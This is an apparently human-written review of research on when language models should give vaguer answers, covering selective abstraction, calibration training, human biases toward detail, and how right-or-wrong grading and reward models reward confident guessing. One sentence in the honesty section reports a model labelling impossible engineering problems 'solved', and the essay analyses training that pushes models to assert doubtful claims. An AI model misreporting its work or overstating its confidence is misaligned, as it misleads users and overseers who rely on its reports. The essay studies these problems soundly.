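*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) presents Selective Abstraction, a method for editing long answers without consulting any evidence. The model splits its answer into claims and states its confidence in each. For every claim below a chosen confidence threshold, it writes a series of increasingly vague versions, the last of them blank, and uses the most specific one that reaches the threshold. In a manual check of 582 steps from one version to the next, 96% led to a version that was less specific than the previous one and followed from it.

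They estimate the detail in a claim from the number of people or things it fits. Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London, so "born in London" scores

1 − log(20,313)/log(12,352,844) = 0.39.

"Born in England" fits 135,340 people and scores 0.28. Ellinger and Groh calculate their gain for dates the same way, except for the choice of starting range.

A biography of the film director George Cukor by the small model gpt-oss-20b shows the trade-off between keeping detail and removing unsupported claims. Wikipedia did not support 70% of the original claims. A 75% confidence threshold reduced the unsupported share to 38% and kept 68% of the detail. A 98% threshold reduced the unsupported share to 17% but kept only 18% of the detail. One remaining sentence read "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult."

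Goren and colleagues compared methods by averaging the share of unsupported claims over the amounts of detail a method can keep. Across five models, this average was 21% lower with coarsening than with deletion on biographies, and 13% lower on LongFact. The advantage is clearer than in Huang and colleagues' test, probably because most of these drafts contained far more errors and each claim had several vaguer versions. Vaguer claims are also easier to confirm, so part of the advantage may come from counting claims as wrong when Wikipedia neither confirms nor contradicts them.

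Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, let the user set the target, for example that 90% of the facts in an answer should be correct. They call this Factuality-Controlled Generation. To train a model for it, they took biographies the model had written and removed the facts it was least confident about until the rest met the target. The method deletes facts instead of making them vaguer, so if a single fact contains a birth year and a doubtful birthday, the year is deleted too.

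The table shows how often biographies by Mistral 7B, another small model, met the target:

| Target share of correct facts | No target in the prompt | Target in the prompt | After training, with target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15.9% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| 90% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 23.6% |

Training helped, but stating the target without training did not. For each target, more than three quarters of the trained model's biographies still missed it. A biography with no errors also meets the 90% target, so a user who wanted 90% would have done better to ask for 100%.

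### Training a model to back off

Methods that sample or edit answers need extra computation for every question. Ellinger and Groh instead trained four models to give a suitably vague answer at the first attempt. They used questions about the births and deaths of prominent people, collected 20 answers per question from each model, and found the most detailed value that at least 16 of the answers shared. If 16 answers agreed on the year but not the day, the year became the training target. If most answers were usable but no value was shared by at least 16, the target was "I don't know".

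This procedure uses no correct answers, so it teaches a model to give the answers it already produces consistently. The researchers also added a few questions on other subjects, where the target was the most detailed correct answer that the model reliably rated as more probable than 20 wrong ones.

The table gives results for dates, tested on people left out of the training. Accuracy counts vaguer correct answers as right. The utility score rewards detail, subtracts one point for an error and gives zero for declining to answer. The shares of wrong answers come from comparing the published scores with and without that penalty.

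| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after | Utility before | Best fixed level | Utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 14%, 56% | 86%, 14% | −0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 38%, 69% | 61%, 10% | −0.24 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 61%, 70% | 39%, 19% | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50%, 63% | 48%, 36% | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

Accuracy rose by 9 to 42 points. Training on rewritten single answers, without looking for agreement, slightly lowered the smallest model's scores, so the improvement did not come from extra training alone.

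The column for the best fixed level is a harder comparison. It shows what the untrained model would have scored if all its dates were cut to the same level of detail, such as the year. Ellinger and Groh picked the level that worked best on the test itself, which gives this rule an unfair advantage. The rule was more accurate than training for every model because it was vague about everything.

A trained model can beat the fixed level on utility only by being precise about some people and vague or silent about others. Ministral clearly beat it. Qwen's lead was just within the range that chance could explain, LFM's was negligible, and Gemma did significantly worse.

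On questions about places, the three smaller models again improved and scored higher than the best fixed level, though Ministral's lead over that level could be due to chance. Much of Ministral's improvement came from declining to answer. After training, it got 32% of the place questions right, got 6% wrong, and declined about 62%. Its accuracy before training was 44%. Gemma's utility on places fell slightly, which could also be due to chance.

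Ellinger and Groh also tested four types of question left out of training, such as who wrote a book or whom somebody married. Accuracy rose for all four models, by 11 to 33 points. They then compared each answer with the untrained model's. They ranked a right answer above declining to answer, declining above a wrong answer, and the more detailed of two right answers above the less detailed one.

| Model | Accuracy, before and after | Trained answer better | Untrained answer better |
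|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 7%, 38% | 46% | 4% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 12%, 36% | 32% | 6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 20%, 53% | 39% | 12% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 25%, 36% | 14% | 47% |

Some of the extra right answers contained very little information. Ellinger and Groh compared them with stock replies that anyone could give from the question alone, such as saying that an author wrote the book. About a third of the trained Qwen's right answers were no more detailed than the stock reply.

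Gemma, the largest model, became more accurate, but its answers got worse about three times as often as they got better. It declined about half of these questions before training and only about 3% afterwards, and most of its new answers were wrong. Its training targets probably made this more likely, because Gemma's 20 answers agreed so often that only 2% of its targets on births and deaths were "I don't know", compared with 22% for LFM. Ellinger and Groh suggest that the fixed requirement of 16 out of 20 may have contributed, but they didn't retrain the models with a different requirement.

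Training was more likely to make each of the four models vaguer on questions where the untrained model had been less confident. This held on the new question types and on two other sets of questions, though the strength of the link varied widely. It held even for Gemma, whose answers got worse more often than they got better.

### When a model is consistently wrong

Matching detail to confidence can still produce a wrong answer when a model repeats the same error. When Gemma was asked when the chemist Harold Urey was born, all 20 of its answers gave 1898, but he was born in 1893. The untrained model gave a full date in January 1898, and the trained one said "Harold Urey was born in 1898", which is less specific but still wrong. "The 1890s" would have been right, but a method based on agreement keeps the year when every answer gives the same one. Similarly, all 20 answers said the Kenyan president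 Jomo Kenyatta died in Nairobi, but he died in Mombasa.

Agreement was a worse guide to the truth for Gemma than for some smaller models. Ellinger and Groh scored the training targets for a separate set of people against the correct dates. Gemma's targets had an average utility of 0.26, compared with 0.45 for both Ministral's and Qwen's. Since Gemma's targets were more detailed and rarely "I don't know", the low score must come from errors. A model trained to reproduce such targets would learn the errors too.

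Goren and colleagues' comparison of confidence signals points the same way. They edited biographies by the model gpt-oss-120b using its stated confidence, the probabilities it gave to its own words, or the probability it gave to "True" when asked whether a claim was true or false. The last two columns give the average share of unsupported claims, where lower is better:

| Confidence signal | AUROC | Deleting weak claims | Making them vaguer |
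|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Probability of its own words | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.35 | Not reported | 0.69 |

With either of the better signals, coarsening reduced the unsupported share by about 26% compared with deletion. But coarsening with the worst signal left more errors than deletion with the best one. The worst signal's AUROC of 0.35 is below chance, so the model usually gave a higher probability of "True" to false claims than to true ones. As a result, the method removed detail from the wrong places. This result comes from one model on one task, and the signal may work better with other models or tasks. Gong and colleagues used the same kind of signal to decide which facts to delete, and this may be one reason their trained model missed its targets so often.

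Recalibration can't distinguish the model's wrong birth year for Urey from the years it gets right. Doing that takes information from outside the model. Asking Gemma another 20 times would probably produce 1898 again. A method that checks claims against documents, such as Huang and colleagues', could catch the error if one of the documents gave the correct date.

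## Why do detailed claims sound well informed?

People often judge a detailed claim more probable than a vaguer claim it implies, and they sometimes prefer a narrow wrong estimate to a wide correct one. These habits are partly sensible with human speakers, because people who know more usually give more detail. They are riskier with a language model, which can write an exact date as easily without information as with it.

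### Added detail and the conjunction fallacy

Tversky and Kahneman described a fictional woman named Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% of the students chose the second option, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

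The students apparently judged how well each option fitted the description. When Tversky and Kahneman left the description out and called Linda only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone ranked the options correctly.

Doctors made the same mistake in their own field. Tversky and Kahneman asked them to rank the possible symptoms of a patient with a blood clot in the lung by how probable they were. Shortness of breath is typical and partial paralysis is very unusual, yet most doctors ranked the two together as more probable than partial paralysis. Across five such problems, an average of 91% of doctors made this mistake.

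In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman also asked people to estimate the probability of various events in 1983. Each person saw either the event alone or the event with a possible cause added.

| Event | Added detail | Average estimate without it | Average estimate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | An earthquake in California causes it | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | Russia invades Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
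| American oil consumption falls by 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.22% | 0.36% |

Students made the flood estimates, and 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts, made the others. These tests are closer to ordinary reading than the Linda problem is, because people who read a detailed claim seldom have the vaguer version to compare it with.

Some of the students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who wasn't a feminist, or "probable" to mean something like "plausible". Tversky and Kahneman tested both explanations. When the first option read "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% still rated the longer claim more probable. Another group chose which claim they would bet on to win $10, and 56% chose the longer one. Misunderstanding probably accounts for some of the original 85%, but most people made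 the error without it.

Asking for counts instead of percentages helped much more. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the second group than for the first. When asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made this error. This fell to 11% among students who also estimated how many of the men were over 55. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce the error, so these percentages don't measure how common it is in everyday life.

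### Narrow and wrong, or wide and right

*Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) reports three studies in which people ranked estimates of quantities such as the number of countries in the United Nations in 1987. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) describes the United Nations comparison. Respondents saw the estimates "140–150" and "50–300", learned that the right answer was 159, and said which estimate was better. About 90% preferred the narrow one, although only the wide one contained the answer.

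Preferring the narrow range is more reasonable than it sounds. Its middle is 14 countries from the truth, while the middle of the wide range is 16 away. Under the interval score, where lower is better, the narrow range scores 100 if both are meant as 80% intervals and 370 if both are meant as 95% intervals. The wide range scores 250 in either case. Neither estimate came with a stated confidence, so we can't say the respondents chose the worse one.

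Yaniv and Foster explain such choices as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. Tversky and Kahneman had similarly suggested that an uncertain speaker may pick the message with the highest expected value, which is its value if true multiplied by its probability. By this measure, a forecast of 6–9% inflation can be better than one of 3–12%. The measure is close to Ellinger and Groh's scoring rule with no penalty for errors. Tversky and Kahneman doubted that this explanation fully accounted for the conjunction fallacy, because people also made that error when placing bets and estimating percentages, where being informative brings no reward.

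Mandelkern, a philosopher, and a co-author use the trade-off to defend people against the charge of overconfidence. Someone who guesses "Trump" when asked who will win a nomination may know that "Trump or DeSantis" is safer but find it less useful. This defence works for guesses, but it doesn't excuse a false statement of confidence. In a 1997 paper, Yaniv and Foster asked 43 people for ranges that they were 95% sure contained the answer, and only 43% of the ranges did. The typical person would have needed ranges 17 times as wide to reach 95%. The ranges people gave were also not significantly wider than those from another group told to answer as if a friend had asked in casual conversation, so the request for 95% confidence seems to have had little effect.

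People are especially prone to giving too much detail when they know little. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let people choose how precisely to answer and found that those with little knowledge often gave more detail than their own confidence supported. For such a person, any answer vague enough to be safe seems too vague to be worth giving. People could avoid choosing between the two when they were allowed to answer "don't know".

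### Predicting the score and missing the winner

Asking for detail may also change what a forecaster thinks about. *The Devil Is in the Specificity* (Yoon, Suk and colleagues, 2013) found that people who predicted the score of a football match were worse at predicting who would win than people who predicted only the winner. The paper calls this the prediction-specificity effect. The rules of probability don't explain it, since anyone asked for a score could choose a winner first and then guess a score to match.

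Their first study used records from a Korean betting company. The abstract reports 19 billion bets, while the Association for Psychological Science's *When Deciding How to Bet, Less Detailed Information May Be Better* reports 1.9 billion. The sample is large either way, but people who choose to bet on scores may differ from people who bet on winners. Three laboratory studies avoided this problem by assigning people to predict either scores or winners, and each found the same effect. Yoon and colleagues concluded that predicting a score led people to give too little weight to their overall impression of the teams.

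*Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* (Kelly, 2015) questions the laboratory studies because each had only 65 to 100 participants and 16 to 18 matches. Participants in one group were also paid for naming the winner and those in the other for getting the exact score, which is so hard that they may not have tried. Kelly ran 19 larger experiments, with 10,895 people and 724 matches in four sports, and in most of them paid everyone for naming the winner. Because upsets are common, Kelly measured how often people picked the betting market's favourite instead of how often they were right.

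In 18 of these experiments, people in the score group also picked a winner separately. They chose the favourite less often than the winner-only group in 16 of the 18, and the average difference across all 18 was about 2 percentage points, so the effect seems real, though it is small. Favourites won 57.7% of the matches, so switching from favourites to their opponents in 2% of cases would lower accuracy by only about 0.3 points.

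Kelly's experiments also suggest a cause. In one hockey experiment, 74.8% of people who predicted only the winner chose the favourite, compared with 70.8% of those who also predicted the score. The figure was 75.2% among people who first predicted something irrelevant, such as the temperature, so making an extra prediction did not by itself lower it. Kelly argues that predicting relevant details makes people think of information that is less useful, and so give less weight to better evidence such as the teams' records.

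Neither Yoon and colleagues nor Kelly tested language models. A model that writes out details before choosing a winner might be swayed by them too, but results from people can't establish that. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same matches in separate conversations, asking for only the winner in some and for the score before the winner in others.

### What readers infer from a model's explanation

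Readers of a chatbot's answer have to judge it from the words alone. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared these judgements with the models' internal confidence. They showed people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked for the probability that the answer was right. Each person judged 40 answers. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance:

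| Model | Type of question | Model's internal confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | Short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had useful information about which answers were right, but little of it reached the readers. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy, perhaps partly because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. That selection can't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

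A second experiment varied the length of the explanation and the confidence it expressed. For GPT-3.5, the median length was 115 words for long explanations and 34 for short ones. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People trusted longer explanations more but were no better at spotting wrong answers with them. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with just the answer and the phrase, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Length isn't the same as specificity, but a longer explanation usually makes more claims and so has more ways to be wrong.

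The phrases strongly affected the probabilities people gave, which were lowest after "I am not sure", higher after "I am somewhat sure", and highest after "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases in which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, readers' calibration and discrimination were both better than with the models' ordinary explanations.

Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't give a reader a better one. On the multiple-choice questions, people also gave their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they disagreed, people were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Matching the phrases to the model's confidence didn't make people's own answers more accurate. Outside an experiment, though, a reader who doubts an answer can look it up.

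Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Language Models*, call a model calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. They trained a small model to include statements such as "I estimate a 30% chance of...", and its readers' forecasts were better calibrated than those of people who read text from models trained only for factual accuracy. A model whose text led every reader to forecast the base rate would also count as calibrated under this definition.

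These reader studies used models that are now old. Newer models may express doubt differently, but a reader still can't see their internal confidence.

### Is a calibrated assistant always best?

People can also pick up an AI's level of confidence and apply it to their own judgements. In the experiment on classifying blood cells, novices became better calibrated after practising with a network's overcautious probabilities but not after practising with its calibrated ones. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* attributes this to the gap in ability between the network and the novices. The network was so accurate that more than 80% of its calibrated probabilities were either 10% or lower or 90% or higher. Almost half of the novices' own forecasts were that extreme at the start, though they were right only about 70% of the time. The network's calibrated probabilities therefore gave the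 overconfident novices no example of caution.

The researchers also checked whether the novices had learned which cells were hard to classify. They recalibrated everyone's forecasts from before and after the practice, which cancels any general shift towards caution. After this adjustment, all three groups still showed a slight improvement of about the same size, including the group that had seen no probabilities.

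The network's cautious probabilities were therefore better for teaching, but someone who simply adopted them as forecasts would have had a Brier score about 0.03 worse than with the calibrated ones. The cautious probabilities would presumably also have been bad for teaching a person who was too timid to begin with.

Calibrated probabilities may not always lead to the best decisions. The paper cites a 2022 study in which exaggerating an AI's confidence could make people's decisions more accurate, because they trusted its advice more. That can help only when the advice is better than people's own judgment, and users often can't tell whether it is. The researchers say their results don't justify secretly misreporting a model's uncertainty. They want the calibrated probability to remain available and any version altered for teaching to be clearly labelled. Their experiment involved one task,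 one session and an image classifier, so it doesn't show how people would respond to a language model's hedges.

### When detail is a good sign

Detail can be good evidence of knowledge when the speaker is a person. In another of their 1997 studies, Yaniv and Foster gave 44 students 42 questions about dates and other quantities, and let them choose how precise to make each answer. For a date, the choices ranged from a span of centuries to a single year. The table leaves out the coarsest scale, which always contained the correct answer.

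| Scale chosen | Answers that were right | Estimate if students had used this scale for every question |
|---|---|---|
| Second coarsest | 51% | 67% |
| Third | 37% | 43% |
| Fourth | 46% | 24% |
| Fifth | 55% | 13% |
| Finest | 56% | 5% |

The most detailed answers were right about as often as the vague ones because students gave detailed answers mainly when they knew more. The last column uses the middle of each chosen range as the student's best guess, which probably exaggerates the contrast, but the difference between 56% and 5% is too large to come from that alone. Professionals seem to show a similar pattern. *Forecast Uncertainty and Forecast Precision* cites research finding that stock analysts who gave round earnings forecasts were more likely to show signs of being poorly informed than those who gave precise ones.

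Detail is stronger evidence that a speaker is informed when uninformed speakers rarely give it. Suppose half of the people you ask know a date, and 90% of those who know it state it exactly. If only 10% of the others invent an exact date, someone who gives you an exact date has a 90% chance of knowing the real one. If 90% of the others invent one, the chance is 50%, the same as before the person spoke.

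Many language models are closer to the second case. The models that Yona and colleagues tested in 2024 rarely gave a vaguer answer even when the exact one was wrong. On the AA-Omniscience test, Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of all questions right and 76% of those it answered, so the fact that it answered was only a weak sign that it was right. It was a stronger sign for Gemini 4 Carbon, which declined more often and got 59% of all questions right but 93% of those it answered. Whether a detailed answer is a good sign therefore depends on the model, and readers can't tell from the prose style which kind of model they are using.

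The other reason to trust a detailed human answer is that the speaker usually faces consequences for mistakes. An expert who invents figures can lose a reputation or a job. This safeguard is imperfect even among people because, as Yaniv and Foster point out, listeners reward an informative answer at once but discover errors only later. A model has no personal reputation to lose in a conversation. Its developer does, but that makes the model's answers more careful only if the developer trains it to avoid unsupported detail. Training on raters' preferences can instead reward detail that nobody has checked.

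## Does training for detail make models less honest?

Honesty here means that a model's claims match what its own signals indicate, so a model can make more false claims without becoming less honest. Experiments that reward detail have counted false claims but have not measured honesty. The clearest evidence of damage to honesty is that the grading programs used in training tend to give confident wording higher scores, even when the answer is wrong.

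### Error, overconfidence and dishonesty

Training could do harm in three ways, each of which takes different evidence to establish:

| Harm | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| More false claims | The model gives the same wrong birth year in all 20 attempts | Fact-checks of answers from before and after training |
| Confidence above the model's own estimate | The model says it is 95% sure of a year that it gives in only 6 of 20 attempts | Stated confidence compared with a separate measure of the model's confidence |
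| Asserting what internal signals mark as doubtful | The model states a year flatly while its internal activity marks the claim as probably false | A reading of those signals while the model answers |

Only the last two are clearly failures of honesty. Gemma repeatedly gave a wrong birth year for Harold Urey, but nothing in its answers suggested that it could have given a more accurate one.

Poor calibration doesn't prove dishonesty. Suppose a model says it is 95% sure of each of its answers, but only 60% are right. If it also repeats those answers in 95% of further attempts, its stated confidence matches its own estimate, but that estimate is wrong. If it repeats them only 60% of the time, it has probably overstated its confidence. Even then the evidence isn't conclusive, because different measures of a model's confidence often disagree.

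The last harm should be testable. Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, carry information about whether a statement is accurate. Researchers could train a detector on these activations and count how often the model states without hedging a claim that the detector marks as doubtful. Sometimes the text itself shows the conflict, as when Opus 5 labelled impossible engineering problems "solved" while stating that they exceeded a limit.

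Getting the relevant fact right in another conversation is weaker evidence of dishonesty. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, followed by a fact that ruled one of them out. In one of their illustrations, a model has to choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein and is told that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. It may still pick Einstein, because it has so often seen his name next to that theory. When models replied with only a name, between 2.5% and 37.2% of answers were wrong across 2,925 questions and eight combinations of model and reasoning setting.

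The model made many of these errors even though it answered correctly when asked about the deciding facts separately. So it had the knowledge but didn't use it. That would be dishonest only if the model also detected the conflict when it answered, which these tests can't show.

### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

Some false claims arise without any reward for detail. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model pretrained to predict a very large body of text will still make errors on arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, we should expect it to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the share of facts seen exactly once is a good estimate of how often the model will face a fact it has never seen.

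Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors persist because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so declining to answer is never the best choice.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If an error costs c points, the expected score is

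p − c(1 − p),

which is above zero only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, we set c/(1 + c) equal to t and solve for the penalty:

c = t/(1 − t).

A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 point, 75% needs 3 and 90% needs 9. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for the 75% threshold, but a penalty of 2 gives a threshold of 67%.)

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten widely used tests of language models, covering subjects from science to software repair. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, and under its instructions an admission of ignorance might score lower than a passable answer containing invented facts.

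Developers can also build the penalty into the training reward. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes giving one point for a right answer, zero for "I don't know" and a deduction for a wrong answer, with the size of the deduction depending on the subject. It suggests deducting 1 point for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. With a deduction of 100, a diagnosis would be worth offering only above 99% confidence.

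Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the threshold in each question. This would be fairer to the model, and it also matters for honesty, because a guess doesn't mislead anyone when the instructions ask for a best guess. The harm comes when a model that has learned to guess in tests also guesses, without warning, when a user wants facts.

The argument shows what a good test-taker should do, but there is less evidence that training makes models do it. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that small models trained on correctness alone were more overconfident than models trained with rewards based on the Brier score.

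Models trained to reason at length, mainly on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, also provide suggestive evidence. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compares two of them with similar models that lacked this training. In long factual answers, web searches supported 45% of DeepSeek-R1's claims, compared with 55% for DeepSeek-V3. For QwQ-32B and Qwen 2.5 32B, the figures were 38% and 51%. A tendency to add detail can't explain the DeepSeek result, because R1 also made fewer supported claims per answer than V3. But the paired models may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of right-or-wrong rewards.

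### From guesses to invented details

The same reasoning seems to extend to the amount of detail in an answer. Kalai and colleagues note that right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for leaving out dubious details, but their proof covers only the choice between answering and declining to answer, so applying it to detail is an inference.

As in the Guildhall example, exact matching rewards guessing at the detail, however weak the guess. If a model is 95% sure of somebody's birth year but has no idea of the day, a made-up full date in that year has a 0.26% chance of earning a point, while the year alone has no chance. The model therefore scores better on average when it replaces a claim that is probably true with one that is almost certainly false.

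Adding a penalty for errors doesn't fully solve this. If the grader still marks an answer with only the year as wrong, the model loses points for giving it and scores higher by saying "I don't know". The penalty stops the model from making up an exact date, but the reader no longer gets the year either.

Partial credit does solve it, and a little is enough when the detail is pure guesswork. If errors cost nothing, the vaguer answer is better whenever its share of the full mark is larger than

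probability of the detailed answer / probability of the vaguer answer.

When the year is known, a day picked at random has a 1/365 chance of being right, so giving the year alone even 1% of the full mark would remove the incentive to invent a day. Partial credit is harder to set when the model has some information about the day. If it assigns 40% probability to a particular day and 80% to the year, the year alone must earn more than half marks to remove the incentive to guess.

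Reinforcement learning also strengthens a behaviour only after it has earned a reward. A random date would be right about once in 365 attempts, so it might rarely be rewarded, but under exact matching an answer that gave only the year would never be. I expect the pressure to invent detail to be strongest for guesses that succeed fairly often, such as the city where a politician was born.

### What preference training rewards

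Much of the training after pretraining relies on preferences instead of answer keys. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second program, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers the reward model scores highly. A related method, direct preference optimization, trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

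OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, whose charts Kalai and colleagues reprint, gave an early sign that reinforcement learning could damage calibration. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, but they matched much less well after reinforcement learning.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found the same problem in models' stated confidence. They asked two pairs of open models to answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. Only one model in each pair had been through preference training. The preference-trained models gave mostly high ratings, while the others used a wide range.

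To find out why, Leng and colleagues attached confidence ratings to existing answers and gave them to reward models. When two copies of an answer differed only in the rating, the reward models consistently gave a higher score to the copy with the higher rating, whether the answer was good or bad. In the main experiments, ordinary RLHF generally raised accuracy, but it also raised calibration error and lowered AUROC, which recalibration can't restore.

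To fix this, they retrained the reward model to give higher scores to high confidence on good answers and to low confidence on bad ones. Compared with ordinary RLHF, this lowered one model's calibration error by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points on a set of school mathematics problems.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, studied the probabilities that models assign to the answers in multiple-choice tests. After preference training, the models' calibration errors were between 14% and 20%. They attribute this to "preference collapse". If 70% of people prefer one answer to another, training can push the model towards choosing it nearly every time. This tendency then carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts almost all its probability on one option whether or not it is right. Further training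 on questions with known answers cut the errors to between 2% and 7%.

These two results have different implications for honesty. Preference collapse distorts the model's own probabilities, so a model that reported them accurately would still be overconfident. A reward for high stated ratings could instead teach a model to claim more confidence than its own estimate supports. To confirm that, researchers would have to measure the model's stated confidence and its own probabilities on the same answers.

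*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still lists worse calibration as a common result of this training, even when accuracy improves. It also cites a study in which models were significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

Recent reward models still penalize hedging. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including the top model on a standard ranking. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers and left others as flat statements. A good grader should rank a flat right answer highest, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and, last, a flat wrong answer. All five reward models scored flat wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. When only the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer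 fell by 22.6% on average.

Fein and colleagues then found the direction in each reward model's activations that separated hedged from flat answers, and removed it. Afterwards, the reward models scored flat answers higher on questions where they could identify the right answer, and hedged answers higher where they couldn't. The models apparently contained useful information about their own uncertainty, which their general bias against hedging had hidden.

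### Do graders prefer detail?

The evidence about detail is much less consistent than the evidence about confidence. Steyvers and colleagues found that people trust longer explanations more, and older reward models also favoured length. But when Fein and colleagues rewrote correct solutions to maths problems at nearly three times the length, several newer reward models became less likely to choose them over wrong ones. The developers of these models had tried to remove the preference for long answers and had apparently overcorrected.

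Some graders even favour vagueness. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to make answers vaguer while keeping other features similar. One answer described how exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague version replaced this with "helps with weight" and "supports health". Four reward models chose the vague versions much more often than people did, and disagreed with the majority of human raters on more than half of the pairs.

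Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements may escape criticism in the training data because they are harder to prove false. When they added examples in which the vague answer was marked as worse, reward-model disagreement with people about vagueness fell by 22.8 percentage points. All four reward models had learned from the same collection of preferences, so the bias toward vague answers may be less common in models trained on other data. The vague answers also made many general claims instead of a few specific ones, which is different from giving only the year because the day is uncertain.

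A penalty for false claims can push a model towards hedging everything. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, discourages this by cutting the remaining reward by about 10% for each uncertain phrase beyond an allowance, which grows with the length of the description. Five extra phrases cut the reward by about 39% in total. The reduction applies even when the uncertainty is justified, so a model could lose reward for correctly describing details in a blurred photograph as uncertain.

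### Rewarding detail only when it is right

Two projects tried to encourage detail and accuracy together. *InFact* (Cohen, Biswas and de Melo, 2025) used 3,000 questions whose correct answers were ranked by how informative they were. For Barack Obama's birthplace, the United States ranks below Honolulu, which ranks below the hospital. For questions with several answers, longer correct lists rank higher.

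The first stage of training depends on what the model already answers. If the answer is correct but vague, the training target is a more detailed one. If the answer is wrong, the target is "I don't know". If the model already gives the most detailed answer, the method leaves it unchanged.

The second stage rewards detail but discourages weak guesses. A correct answer at level j scores 1/√j, where level 1 is the most detailed, so the most detailed answer scores 1 and the next scores 0.71. "I don't know" scores zero, and a wrong answer loses a point. The most detailed answer therefore has the higher expected score only if it is at least 85% as likely to be correct as the next one.

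The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of factual questions, calculated from the published precision and recall. The middle row for each set shows a comparison model that Cohen and colleagues trained only on the most detailed correct answers, with no examples of declining to answer.

| Questions | Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Original | 53.5% | 46.5% | 0% |
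| TriviaQA | Most detailed answers only | 54.7% | 45.3% | 0% |
| TriviaQA | InFact | 47.2% | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| PopQA | Original | 38.5% | 61.5% | 0% |
| PopQA | Most detailed answers only | 37.1% | 62.9% | 0% |
| PopQA | InFact | 35.9% | 18.9% | 45.2% |

InFact cut wrong answers by more than half and lost few right ones. If training otherwise left the model's answers unchanged, it would have correctly answered only about 19% of the TriviaQA questions it declined, and 6% of those on PopQA. On GRANOLA QA, which accepts answers at several levels of detail, accuracy rose from 61% to 75% and the informativeness score rose from 53 to 64. So the model became more detailed and made fewer errors, mainly because it had learned when to decline.

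Training on detailed answers alone hardly changed the number of errors. This is some evidence that detailed examples don't do much harm by themselves, but the comparison model's figures may be unreliable. On two other question sets, its published recall is higher than its precision, which is impossible under the paper's definitions.

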